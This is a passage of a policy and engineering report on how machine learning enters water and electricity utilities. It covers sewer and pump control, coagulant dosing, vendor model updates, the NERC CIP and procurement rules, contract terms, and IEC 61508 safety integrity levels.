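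In South Bend, Indiana, software controls the sewers directly. The city's old sewers could not handle heavy flows and discharged an average of 1 to 2 billion gallons a year, according to the International Water Association (IWA). In 2011 the city agreed to a control plan estimated to cost more than $860 million. It also installed a system from the supplier Xylem that uses sensors and gates to share spare capacity between parts of the network.

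In a simplified example, a main sewer can carry 60 million gallons a day to the treatment plant, and fixed gates limit each of two districts to 30 million. A storm brings 45 million gallons a day to the eastern district and 10 million to the western one. The eastern sewer overflows by 15 million gallons a day while 20 million of the western district's allowance goes unused. A controller that measures both districts can prevent the overflow by opening the eastern gate further.

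The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) credits South Bend's programme with cutting overflow volumes by more than 70 per cent, or roughly 1 billion gallons a year, and avoiding $500 million of construction. The figures are consistent with IWA's, since 1 billion gallons is 70 per cent of about 1.4 billion. They are more credible because a regulator published them, although the measurements probably came from the city's own sensors. The gates may not account for the whole reduction, because rainfall varies and the city also used the data to plan sewer cleaning. GX Contractor's *Project Profile* reports that the cleaning improved flow.

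South Bend's system has 13 automated gates and valves, and operators can override it at any time. This is closed-loop control, but it may not be machine learning. EPA and IWA compare the method to a commodities market, and a programmer can write market rules by hand. South Bend is therefore weak evidence for learned models, though it is good evidence for automation. It also shows that a ban on AI might change little, because a controller that receives a false low reading may send water into a full pipe whether its rules came from a programmer or from data.

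### Scheduling pumps

Pumping uses a lot of electricity, and a utility with storage can choose when to pump. In October 2018, United Utilities signed an agreement with Emagin, the Canadian start-up behind the AI system HARVI. Utility Week called United Utilities the first UK water company to introduce large-scale AI into its operational systems. At the time, HARVI advised staff on how to run the pumps, using data on weather, demand, pump performance and electricity prices, according to Digitalisation World's *United Utilities signs AI deal*. A 12-week trial in Oldham showed energy savings of 22 per cent, and the company planned to extend HARVI across the region by the end of 2019.

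The 22 per cent figure comes from the announcement of a commercial deal, so it is best read as the companies' own. Twelve weeks also cannot cover both summer and winter demand. "Energy savings" is ambiguous, because a utility can cut its electricity bill without using less electricity.

A hypothetical town is forecast to use 12,000 cubic metres of water a day, at 250 an hour from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and 625 an hour the rest of the day. (Real demand has sharper peaks.) Two pumps can each deliver 500 cubic metres an hour, using half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre. Electricity costs 10p per kilowatt-hour at night and 25p by day. The town's hilltop tank holds 7,000 cubic metres, of which the utility keeps 1,000 for fires and other emergencies.

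The simplest plan is to run one pump all day and night, which costs £200 at night and £1,000 by day, or £1,200 in all. A cheaper plan is to run both pumps at night. They deliver 8,000 cubic metres, of which the town uses 2,000, and the rest raises the tank from 1,000 to 7,000 cubic metres. By day the tank supplies 6,000 cubic metres, and one pump runs from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. to supply the other 4,000. This plan costs £400 at night and £500 by day. The total of £900 is 25 per cent lower, although both plans use 6,000 kilowatt-hours.

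The saving depends on letting the tank run down. If the day is hot and people use 750 cubic metres an hour from 6 a.m., the forecast will have been a sixth below actual demand, and the tank will empty early unless someone changes the schedule.

| Time | Planned tank level (cubic metres) | Actual level (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 10 a.m. | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| 2 p.m. | 2,000 | 1,000 |
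| 6 p.m. | 1,500 | 0 |
| 10 p.m. | 1,000 | 0 |

Customers would notice little at first. Each metre of water height adds about 0.1 bar of pressure, so if the tank is 7 metres deep, a fall from full to the 1,000 mark lowers the pressure by about 0.6 bar. After 6 p.m. the one running pump supplies only two-thirds of demand. The highest houses lose water first, and where the pressure drops far enough, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks in the pipes.

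An operator who compares the two levels at 10 a.m. can prevent this by starting the afternoon pump at once. The tank then ends the day at exactly 1,000 cubic metres, and the extra pumping costs £250. Without an attentive operator, a utility depends on hard limits, which are fixed rules in the local controller or the wiring that override any schedule. Typical hard limits stop only some bad schedules.

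| Hard limit | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| High-level switch turns the pumps off | Overfilling the tank | Keeping the tank too full for days, so that the water gets old and loses its chlorine |
| Low-level switch starts another pump | Draining the tank, if a pump and enough treated water are available | A shortage when the other pump is broken |
| Low-inlet-pressure trip stops a pump | Running the pump dry | The shortage itself, which gets worse when the pump stops |
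| High-pressure trip stops a pump | Bursting a main by pumping against a closed valve | Smaller pressure changes that stir up sediment and discolour the water |
| Cap on motor starts per hour | Wearing out the motor by rapid switching | Pumping at the most expensive time |

In the example, a low-level switch set at 1,000 cubic metres would start the second pump at 2 p.m., and the tank would begin to refill. The switch needs its own sensor, however. If it shares the main level gauge with the scheduling software and that gauge sticks at 4,000 cubic metres, neither will respond as the tank empties. A separate float switch costs little and avoids this problem.

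To use less electricity, a utility has to pump more efficiently or at lower pressure. K-water's software works out the minimum pressure its reservoirs need and picks a combination of pumps to match. Pumping water up 50 metres instead of 55 saves about 9 per cent of the energy, but leaves less pressure to spare if demand is higher than expected. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports a saving of more than 5 per cent in electricity costs and describes the energy system as suggesting operating plans.

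### Setting chemical doses

River water contains fine particles that repel one another and stay suspended. A coagulant, often an aluminium salt, makes them clump together so that they settle or a filter catches them. With too little coagulant, particles pass through the filters, and some may be parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine barely affects. Too much wastes money and can leave aluminium in the water. The right dose changes as the river water changes, so operators traditionally run a jar test, in which they stir different doses into beakers of raw water and see which clears best.

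K-water has automated this decision. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes the steps:

1. Sensors measure the temperature, acidity, cloudiness (turbidity) and electrical conductivity of the raw water.
2. The software assigns the water to one of ten types, such as normal, highly turbid, affected by heavy rain or full of algae.
3. A regression model for that type predicts the dose.
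4. The dosing pump applies the dose automatically, and the software adjusts it as new measurements arrive.

K-water's models run every one to five minutes, whereas its operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. At a plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres an hour, a half-hour delay would give 5,000 cubic metres the wrong dose. This is a good reason to use closed-loop control, especially when a storm muddies the river at night and few staff are on duty.

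The measured benefit is small. K-water reports a 4 per cent cut in chemical use at its Hwaseong plant, where it completed the pilot in 2022. Shin's slides show the system at 43 plants. The programme saves $1.94 million a year on chemicals and disinfection, or about $45,000 per plant if spread across all 43. Cheaper inspections save more, at $3.15 million. All these figures come from K-water itself. A 4 per cent change could also come from a year of cleaner river water. K-water could settle this by alternating weeks of automatic and manual dosing and publishing the clarity of the treated water alongside the doses. Shin also lists more stable water quality among the results but gives no figure for it.

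Like K-water, the city of Daejeon uses automatic dosing. It announced full operation of an AI system at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

Huang, Chen and colleagues write in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most machine-learning approaches to coagulant dosing train on operators' past decisions, which vary from one operator to the next. They based their own system on the chemistry of the reaction. If operators habitually add a little extra to be safe, a model that copies them will do so too. A model tuned to use less may be cutting waste or a safety margin, and a figure for chemical savings cannot show which.

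Rare conditions are a problem here, as they were in Winter Storm Elliott. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data, which may not include the worst flood the river can produce. Shin lists random forests among the company's models, and a random forest cannot predict a value higher than those it trained on. If K-water uses one to set doses, water with record turbidity would get at most the largest dose in the training data, even if it needed more. The software could also misclassify the water and apply the wrong model.

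Fixed limits on the dose catch only absurd outputs. If the controller accepts anything from 10 to 60 milligrams per litre and the water needs 40, it will accept 20. A turbidity meter after the filters should detect the resulting cloudiness, but water can take hours to get that far. The last safeguard is an automatic shutdown that stops cloudy or under-chlorinated water from leaving the plant. Because the shutdown is a protective function, it would contain no learned model under the narrow form of the exclusion assumption, though the dosing controller still could. This division is sensible if the shutdown has its own working sensors and the town has enough stored water to last until staff fix the dose.

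### Time to notice, and contamination that nobody notices

Storage gives water utilities more time to respond to problems than grid operators have. In the pump example, the tank took eight hours to fall to the 1,000 mark and another four to empty, whereas a grid operator may have only seconds. But sewers have little spare room in a storm, and the pump-failure alarm at South Platte gives staff only minutes.

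Having time to correct an error helps only if someone notices it. Customers notice a power cut at once, but contaminated water can look and taste normal. Laboratory tests for faecal bacteria usually need about a day of incubation, and people may have drunk the water by then. Utilities therefore rely on continuous measurements such as chlorine and turbidity, which indicate whether treatment is working but do not detect germs directly.

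Treatment works do not always have those measurements. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates drinking-water quality in England and Wales, reports in *Drinking Water 2025* that 39 of Thames Water's treatment works lacked adequate chlorine monitoring after the contact tank, where disinfection takes place. The finding is not about AI, but a utility that automated dosing at such a plant would have no reliable way to check the disinfection. An operator's right to override and an automatic shutdown would be of little use without a measurement to trigger them.

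### Which water rules apply

No American rule for water systems matches NERC's mandatory security standards for the grid. The main federal duty comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which requires drinking-water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to EPA that they have done both. According to EPA's *AWIA Section 2013/SDWA Section 1433*, the assessment must cover "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", as well as monitoring, chemical use, and operation and maintenance. In *Cybersecurity Assessments*, EPA interprets this as requiring a cybersecurity assessment.

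A learned dosing controller is an automated system, so a utility should include it. The law leaves several gaps, though:

- It addresses malevolent acts and natural hazards, and a model that slowly drifts is neither.
- EPA does not require any particular standard or method, so an assessment could mention the controller without testing its doses.
- Reviews are due only every five years. A utility that certified its assessment in June 2026 and installed a learned controller in July might not have to review the assessment until 2031.
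- Wastewater systems do not have to certify anything, which leaves out sewer controls like South Bend's.

The emergency plan may be the more useful document, because it can describe how staff would run the plant by hand. Systems that serve 3,301 to 49,999 people have until 31 December 2026 to certify their plans.

The cybersecurity guidance from EPA (2023), revised in 2024, has a section on AI risks but imposes no legal requirements. In June 2026 the State of Tennessee's *EPA Advisory* (2026) publicised an EPA warning about protecting sensitive operational information. AI companies had been using public-records requests to ask utilities for such data, including SCADA logs. EPA is considering whether it needs more authority over cybersecurity, according to Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks*.

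In England and Wales, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 impose mandatory security duties on companies that supply drinking water to at least 200,000 people. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on the Implementation of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations* (2025), there are 17 such companies. Each must submit a self-assessment every year. The inspectorate audited every company's assessment in 2023 and 2024, and served two companies with legal notices to improve theirs. The inspectorate's report for Wales explains that its definition of operational technology includes chemical dosing pumps and the systems that shut a plant down to protect water quality, so a learned controller for those pumps is within scope. But companies rate themselves mainly on their resilience to attackers, and a secure controller can still set the wrong dose.

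The duty to assess risks to the water itself fits that problem better, because a bad dose is a risk to the water whether a person or a model chose it. Companies in England must assess risks from source to tap and report them to the Drinking Water Inspectorate. The quality of these assessments varies. In a July 2025 audit of United Utilities, the inspectorate found that nearly all risks had the same score and were labelled as already reduced to the company's target. Such a list would not help anyone find the automated decision that most needs checking. This was the inspectorate's only on-site audit of such plans that year, partly because its team was short of staff.

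Neither duty mentions AI, and British guidance on it is at an early stage. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance and codes of practice* lists documents up to August 2026, none of them about AI. Whittaker's *AI in the water sector*, a law firm's summary, says Ofwat's plan of June 2026 is not a full regulatory framework. Under the plan, companies remain responsible for what their AI produces, and Ofwat promises practical guidance later. The government intends to abolish Ofwat, so a successor may have to write that guidance or may choose another approach.

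Some utilities are writing their own rules for AI. Scottish Water's AI policy requires that people can override AI decisions when necessary. K-water is leading work on an international standard for designing and evaluating AI treatment plants, with a target of 2027. K-water has more experience than almost anyone, but it also hopes to export the technology, so regulators in other countries should examine the proposed tests closely.

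### Utilities with only a few staff

A small utility may have one or two operators who also read meters, repair pumps and answer the phone. American systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer do not have to certify an assessment, and British companies below the 200,000 threshold are normally outside the NIS Regulations, although the regulator can include individual companies. Water Online's *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks* reports that, at a briefing in February 2026, an EPA official described a continued increase in attacks aimed at small and medium utilities.

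Small utilities would gain little from a system like K-water's. Its expansion cost $31.9 million, or roughly $740,000 for each of 43 plants. A village that spends $20,000 a year on coagulant would save $800 a year if it matched the 4 per cent cut at Hwaseong. A cheap product that alerts the operator at home to a falling tank level or cloudy water would probably be worth more, because the plant may be unstaffed at night.

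Small utilities also have the most trouble testing a model and keeping a fallback. They have few records, so a supplier would probably train the model on data from other towns, and nobody on the staff may know how to check it. The U.S. Department of Agriculture pays for "circuit riders", technicians who visit rural water systems to help with everyday problems, and the National Rural Water Association trains them in cybersecurity. Circuit riders could also help an operator compare a model's doses with jar tests a few times a year, including after heavy rain. These comparisons would test the model on the town's own water and keep the operator in practice at setting the dose by hand.

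## How AI arrives through vendor updates and purchasing

Comparing a model's doses with jar tests helps only if the operator knows that the product contains a model and that the model hasn't changed since the utility tested it. Suppliers can change a learned model, or add one, in software that a utility approved years ago. Utilities already track what they depend on through purchasing and, on the bulk grid, through NERC's security rules, but both developed around equipment and ordinary software.

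### Four ways in

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* lists three changes that can bypass a utility's approval process: a supplier switches on a new feature in an approved product, a model update alters what an operator sees on screen, or an employee connects an approved tool to new data. Ampyx sells security advice to utilities, so it benefits if they worry about gaps in their controls. AI can also arrive when a utility buys a forecast or analysis as a service, as in earlier cases.

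A vendor can add a language model to a product that a utility has already approved, as happened with office software. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini language model to the business and enterprise plans of Workspace, its email and document software, and raised the price. Gemini had previously been a paid extra. Now customers had it unless an administrator switched it off. If a maintenance supervisor at a utility then used it to summarise a week of fault reports, the utility would be using a language model in its operations without anyone having ordered one. California's outage assistant also came through software already in use, although CAISO knew about it and took part in the testing.

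A model update is harder to notice because the interface, the fixed format in which one program passes data to another, can stay the same. ECMWF kept the name AIFS when it replaced its learned weather model in May 2026, but it announced the change and supplied test data. A less careful supplier might write only "improved accuracy" in its release notes, which could be true but misleading. Suppose an update cuts the error on 355 ordinary days from 2.5 to 2.1 per cent but raises it on 10 severe days from 4 to 8 per cent. The average error for the year falls from about 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, even though the error doubles on the severe days, when accuracy matters most.

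A utility that buys forecasts as a service, such as the wind and solar forecasts from emsys, never receives the model. The contract can specify when the forecasts arrive and how accurate they should be without mentioning the method.

New connections can make a tool more important, as they did when NESO's solar forecast gained new weather data and new uses. At first, an error could only mislead an engineer who looked at the screen. Later, it could also change the demand forecast, and eventually the amount of reserve. NESO tested for this, but an analyst who linked a purchased forecast to a reserve spreadsheet might not realize that the link needed testing.

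All of these examples are public because a supplier or customer announced them. They show that AI does arrive through vendor updates and purchasing, but unannounced changes leave little public trace, so nobody can estimate from announcements how common such changes are.

### Following a purchase

Engineers at a utility that wants new demand forecasting software might specify hourly forecasts for seven days, an average error below 3 per cent, and a connection to the control room. Specifying results rather than methods is usually good practice, because it lets suppliers offer something better than the engineers had in mind. But a supplier can then meet every requirement with a neural network and never mention it. The engineers could add a line asking which parts of the product are trained on data and who can retrain them.

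When suppliers submit bids, the utility checks whether they are safe to deal with. The *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) of LADWP, the city-owned utility in Los Angeles, includes a questionnaire and separate processes for assessing vendors and for monitoring them later. Such a questionnaire is a convenient place to ask about learned models, but security questionnaires usually focus on matters such as access and known weaknesses. A supplier could therefore answer every question honestly without describing how its forecast works.

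The utility then runs an acceptance test, in which it uses the product for a few weeks, compares the forecasts with actual demand, and pays if the results meet the specification. The test covers only one version of the model, and a supplier that retrains it every month will produce about 60 versions over a five-year contract. A test run in spring also misses the winter peak, so the utility should ask for forecasts of past storms, made with only the information available at the time.

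A regulator may then review the cost. In the United States, a state commission decides which of an investor-owned utility's costs customers must pay, and its staff examine whether the spending was reasonable. Small software contracts get little attention. A $200,000 subscription is 0.4 per cent of a $50 million technology budget and may not be listed separately. A feature that arrives free in an update adds no cost to review. New York's commission therefore has good reason to ask for an inventory of AI separately from its spending reviews. City-owned utilities generally answer to a board or council, which has the same difficulty finding AI by reviewing spending.

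Contract renewal is probably the best opportunity to ask a supplier about AI, because the utility has several years of forecast errors on record and the supplier wants another contract. But purchasing staff may treat renewal as a matter of price, especially if the contract renews automatically, and the engineers who ran the acceptance test may no longer be in those jobs. By then the utility may also have lost its old forecasting method, leaving it dependent on a product that it bought routinely and has not vetted.

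### The 15-minute test

On the bulk grid, NERC's mandatory CIP standards add a security review to this process, but only for certain equipment. The central category is the bulk electric system (BES) cyber asset. The BES generally includes equipment at 100,000 volts or more and the larger power plants. NERC's glossary defines a BES cyber asset as a programmable device that, if "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused", would, "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", harm facilities, systems or equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. A utility cannot exclude a device by arguing that backup equipment would take over.

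A day-ahead forecast does not appear to meet this definition. Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Monday a tool forecasts Tuesday's peak at 92,000 MW, but the actual peak will be 100,000 MW. At 6:30 p.m., staff decide that they have enough plants. The shortage occurs on Tuesday evening, about 24 hours after the error.

The decision causes the harm, because a plant that takes two days to start is already unavailable for Tuesday. But saying the harm begins with the decision doesn't fit the definition well, because for the first 15 minutes, and for many hours afterwards, every line and generator works as well as it would have with a correct forecast.

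The table applies the test to other tools. Each utility classifies its own equipment, and auditors can disagree with it.

| Tool | When a bad output could affect the grid | Likely to meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | The next day | No |
| Seven-day forecast used to approve maintenance | Days later | No |
| Five-minute forecast that feeds dispatch | Within minutes | Possibly, if dispatch depends on it |
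| Software that recommends switching in an emergency | Within minutes | Possibly, if operators depend on it |
| Relay containing a learned model, on a bulk transmission line | In a fraction of a second | Yes |

The standards generally do not cover tools for local lines, no matter how fast the tools work. That would leave out tools for most of the circuits in PG&E's July shut-off.

A time limit makes sense because NERC wrote these standards mainly to stop attackers from disrupting the grid in real time, and someone who can open circuit breakers needs only seconds. Without a limit, almost anything that influences next week's plans could qualify, even a maintenance calendar. But the limit works poorly for errors that take longer to cause harm. A day-ahead forecast that is 8 per cent too low could leave an operator equally short of power whether an attacker or a modelling mistake caused the error.

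A forecasting tool that runs on the same protected network as a covered control system normally counts as a protected cyber asset, so many of the rules on configuration changes apply to it. The purchasing rules do not yet cover protected cyber assets, but FERC has ordered NERC to extend them.

A forecasting service that runs on the supplier's own computers is even further outside. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order that approved the next versions of the CIP standards, notes that the grid equipment maker GE Vernova had asked FERC to address cloud deployment. FERC declined because the subject was outside the scope of that proceeding.

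### What CIP-010 would register

If a learned model runs on a covered device, the standard CIP-010 covers changes to that device. Version 4, now in force, requires the utility to keep a baseline, which is a record of what is on each device or group of devices. The redline in NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft of the next version, shows the five items in the current baseline.

The table compares them with three changes a supplier might make: new weights, new training data, and a new prompt (the written instructions for a language model's task).

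| Baseline item | New weights | New training data | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware, with version | Only if they come in a new firmware version | No | Only if it comes in a new firmware version |
| Commercial or open-source software, with version | Only if the version changes | No | Only if the version changes |
| Custom software | Possibly, if the utility counts the model file | No | Possibly, if the prompt is in the program |
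| Network ports that accept connections | No | No | No |
| Security patches | Only if a patch includes them | No | Only if a patch includes it |

The baseline never includes the training data, although they may explain a change better than anything else. If a supplier removes the five oldest years for a new model, the training data may no longer include a severe winter, and the utility will at best record a new version number.

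Ampyx writes that a model update can change a tool's behaviour without altering the CIP-010 baseline. Under the baseline's list, this is true when a weights file changes but the program's version number does not, and for any model on a supplier's server. But when a supplier delivers new weights as version 8.2 of an installed program, the utility has to record the change from version 8.1.

The utility must authorise and document each recorded change, and update the baseline within 30 days. Before the change, it must work out which security controls could be affected, and afterwards check that they still work. For high-impact systems, which include the largest control centres, it must also test the change first where technically feasible, normally in a test environment.

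These checks cover controls such as passwords, protection against malicious code, and limits on network access, but not the quality of the forecast. A new model that forecasts 8 per cent too low could pass every test because it doesn't affect any of those controls. CIP-010 also requires the utility to verify, where the supplier provides a way, that software came from the right source and that nobody altered it in transit. This check is useful against tampering, but a bad model would still pass if the copy were authentic.

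The next version of CIP-010 may register fewer model changes. FERC approved it in March 2026, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026. Utilities could therefore adopt the new standards from late November, the first of three dates for early adoption. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes the new CIP-010 as moving beyond fixed baselines for physical devices. The purpose is to accommodate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can move between physical ones, rather than learned models.

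NERC's draft removes the list of five items. Utilities would instead have to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of security controls, and they would define for themselves which changes those are. At present, a new version of an application counts as a departure from the baseline regardless of what it does. Under the draft, a utility could reason that a new forecasting model affects no security control and needs no authorisation under this rule. Many utilities will probably still review the model, because the draft gives software updates as an example of changes that may alter a control.

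### What CIP-013 would register

CIP-013 covers purchasing, and version 2 is in force. It requires a utility to have and follow a plan for managing security risks from suppliers of its high- and medium-impact systems, and to have a senior manager approve the plan at least every 15 months. The plan must cover the following items.

| Item in the plan | Would it register a model change? |
|---|---|
| Risks from new equipment and software, or from changing suppliers | At purchase, if the utility asks; usually not for a later update |
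| Notice of security incidents that the supplier identifies | Only if someone had tampered with the model or its data, for example |
| Coordinated response to those incidents | Only after such an incident |
| Notice when a supplier's staff should lose access | No |
| Disclosure of known vulnerabilities | Possibly, if the supplier counts a way to manipulate a prompt |
| Checks that software and patches are authentic and unaltered | It would check the file but not the quality of the model |
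| Controls on the supplier's remote access | They might show that the supplier connected, but not how the model changed |

The first item has the most potential because it does not list the risks a utility must consider, so a utility could decide that every purchase needs a question about learned components. But the standard concerns cyber security, which limits how broadly a utility can apply the rule. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth* (2019), a regional grid body's guide to the standard's first version, distinguished supply-chain risks from other valid risks that belong elsewhere in a utility's plans. An auditor might reasonably count a learned component's poor accuracy in a cold snap among those other risks.

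Timing is a larger problem. *Planning for Procurements as Part of CIP-013 Compliance*, from MRO, another regional body, explains that the plan should apply when a utility prepares to buy equipment, software or services, or to change suppliers. Retraining a model each month under an existing contract is neither a new purchase nor a change of supplier. It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the plan reaches. ReliabilityFirst recommended caution about the word "vendor" because its definition was not in the enforceable text. A weather centre that supplies a utility's forecasting provider may never have had contact with the utility.

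In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen its supply-chain standards within 18 months of the order taking effect. Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* describes a draft that would set deadlines for reassessing suppliers. Fortress sells products for this work, and the draft may change. Regular reassessment would give utilities a regular opportunity to ask about models, but a supplier could still retrain a model several times between reviews.

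### Extending change control

A utility manager could reply that none of this requires a new system, because utilities already have people who authorise changes, forms for recording them, and test environments. They can treat a new model as a change even where NERC does not require them to. Ampyx makes a similar argument and recommends that utilities first list their AI tools, with the data and systems each one connects to, so that every tool can have an owner and a trigger for review.

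Monitoring behaviour instead of components has a precedent in CIP-015-1, a newly approved standard on monitoring internal networks. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains that the standard uses a behavioural baseline: staff establish what normal network traffic looks like and investigate departures from it.

The same idea works well for learned models. When the utility accepts a forecasting model, it can save the model's inputs and outputs for 200 past days, including the worst storms, and rerun the inputs every week. If the model has fixed weights and no randomness, any difference in the outputs means that something has changed. A language model can word its answers differently each time, so the test would have to compare the content of the answers, such as which faulty outage requests the model flags.

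If the supplier sends only finished forecasts, the utility cannot choose the inputs and has to detect changes in the model from the forecast errors, which takes much longer. Suppose the daily error has a standard deviation of 2 per cent of demand, and an update makes every forecast 1 per cent lower. The average error over *n* independent days has a standard error of 2/√*n* per cent, so the shift reaches two standard errors only after 16 days. Even then, the utility would miss it about half the time. Forecast errors often persist from one day to the next, which makes detection slower still. The operator would therefore schedule plants using the changed model for more than two weeks without a clear sign that it had changed.

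Regulators could also extend a reporting system they recently created. The new CIP standards let a utility use an alternative protection when a device cannot perform a required action, for example because it is a sealed "black box". FERC was concerned that only audits would show it how often utilities did this, so it told NERC to collect the reason and the alternative in each case and to report the totals every year without naming companies. A similar count of significant model changes would show whether silent updates are a common problem. It would leave out day-ahead forecasts unless NERC also collected data on systems that the CIP standards don't cover.

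### Contract terms that would help

A utility can begin change control only when it knows about a change, and for a supplier's product that often depends on the contract. CIP-010 and CIP-013 do not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and the actual contract terms are outside the scope of both standards. A utility that wants the following terms has to negotiate them, usually when it buys a product or renews a contract.

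The most basic contract term is notice of model changes. A clause that promises notice of "new software releases" does not cover a new weights file on the supplier's server. The clause should name weights, training data, prompts and sources of input data, and the supplier should ask its own suppliers for equivalent notice. Sixty days' notice would give many utilities time to test a change. The supplier should deliver security patches separately from new models. The CIP standards require utilities to evaluate patches at least every 35 days and then, within another 35, to install them or plan another protection. If an urgent patch comes with a new model, the utility has to accept an untested model or leave a known weakness open for longer.

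Notice of an update is useful only if the utility can retest the product. The contract should let the utility run the new model beside the old one before switching, and should set separate error limits for ordinary and severe days. In the earlier example, an update that doubled the error in storms would still meet a limit on the yearly average. A utility with few staff could have the supplier run the test, as long as the utility keeps some of the test days secret so that the supplier can't tune the model to them.

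Logs let a utility investigate afterwards what an AI system did. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that "most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read", or what it did and why, though this is one person's impression. Forecasts take little storage to log. A seven-day hourly forecast has 168 values, so a tool that runs every hour produces 4,032 values a day. The log should also record the inputs, the model version and any changes staff made to the output. For a language model, it would need the prompt and the documents the model retrieved, which may be confidential, so the contract should specify who can read the log.

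Finally, the utility needs a way to switch off the machine-learning feature while the rest of the product keeps working. Suppliers may offer a setting for this, but it is little use if they have removed the older method. Switching off a neural-network forecast should bring back a simpler forecast or the previous version of the model, and staff should practise the switch at least once a year.

Suppliers have fair objections to some of these terms. A company with 100 customers cannot maintain a different model for each, and every old version needs security fixes. If its product relies on another company's language model, that company may withdraw the model on its own schedule. As a reasonable compromise, suppliers could keep the current and previous versions available for a fixed period and tell customers which outside models the product uses.

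### Lock-in and shared suppliers

Whether a utility gets these terms depends partly on how easily it could leave its supplier. Switching means rebuilding connections to control-room software, moving years of records and retraining staff. If that costs $300,000 and a rival would be $40,000 a year cheaper, the utility would need seven and a half years to recover the money. The existing supplier can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to offer a better contract.

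Lock-in also makes advance notice of a model change less useful. Replacing a product might take 18 months, including the tender, acceptance test and connection. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice of a model that does worse in storms, the utility will have to use that model for well over a year or work without the product. The right to keep the old version until a replacement is ready would protect the utility much more than a longer notice period.

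When many utilities use the same supplier, a bad update can affect them all on the same day. Suppose eight neighbouring system operators each have a peak demand of 50,000 MW and a typical forecast error of 3 per cent, or 1,500 MW. If their errors are independent, the typical error in their combined demand is 1,500 × √8, or about 4,240 MW. If a shared update makes all eight forecasts 3 per cent too low, the combined shortfall is 12,000 MW. Each operator might normally buy power from its neighbours, but they would have scheduled too few plants as well.

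Shared suppliers have advantages too. A product with many users gets more testing in unusual conditions, and the supplier can correct a fault for everyone once one customer reports it. Utilities with the same product could also share a set of test days and negotiate terms together, which would help small utilities most. But they would need permission to compare results. Software contracts often include confidentiality clauses, and a broad one could prevent a utility from warning its neighbours that the latest update had made forecasts worse.

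## Engineering and security standards for AI in control systems

A utility too small to negotiate its own contract terms can still ask a supplier to meet a published standard. IEC 61508, which engineers use to design protective functions, advises against using AI in the more critical of these functions, so it comes closest to the narrow form of the exclusion assumption. Newer documents address AI directly and cover more of a utility's operations, but nearly all are voluntary.

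### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic equipment working correctly. An example is a trip that stops a pump before high pressure bursts a main. Some industries have their own versions of the standard, including IEC 61511 for process plants, which suits the shutdown systems at a water treatment works.

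Engineers work out how reliable a safety trip must be from the hazard it guards against. Suppose a pump would put dangerous pressure on a water main about once in 10 years, and the utility will accept a burst from this cause once in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and 1 in 200 falls within SIL 2.

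| Level | Equipment that has to act once a year or less: chance of a dangerous failure each time | Equipment that acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Now suppose a supplier wants to show by testing alone that a learned model meets SIL 3 in continuous use. Its rate of dangerous failures, *λ*, must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). As in the earlier example of 3,000 trials, 95 per cent confidence means setting this chance to 5 per cent, here with *λ* = 10⁻⁷, so

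*T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours

Testing a single copy of the model would take about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. The supplier could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in less than three and a half years, but it would have to start again whenever it retrained the model. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

Suppliers of conventional safety equipment don't run such tests either. They estimate hardware failure rates from records of how often each component breaks. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, not because it wears out, so the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at each level. For example, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and at the higher levels they test every branch of the program.

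These methods are much less useful for a neural network. Its code is a short program that multiplies and adds, and one input can run nearly every line. A tester could report full coverage without knowing anything about the weights, which determine what the network does. That leaves mostly testing, and a feasible test can prove very little at these failure rates.

### The row on artificial intelligence

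Tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508 rate software techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from highly recommended to not recommended. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post published by Analog Devices, the 2010 edition rates AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

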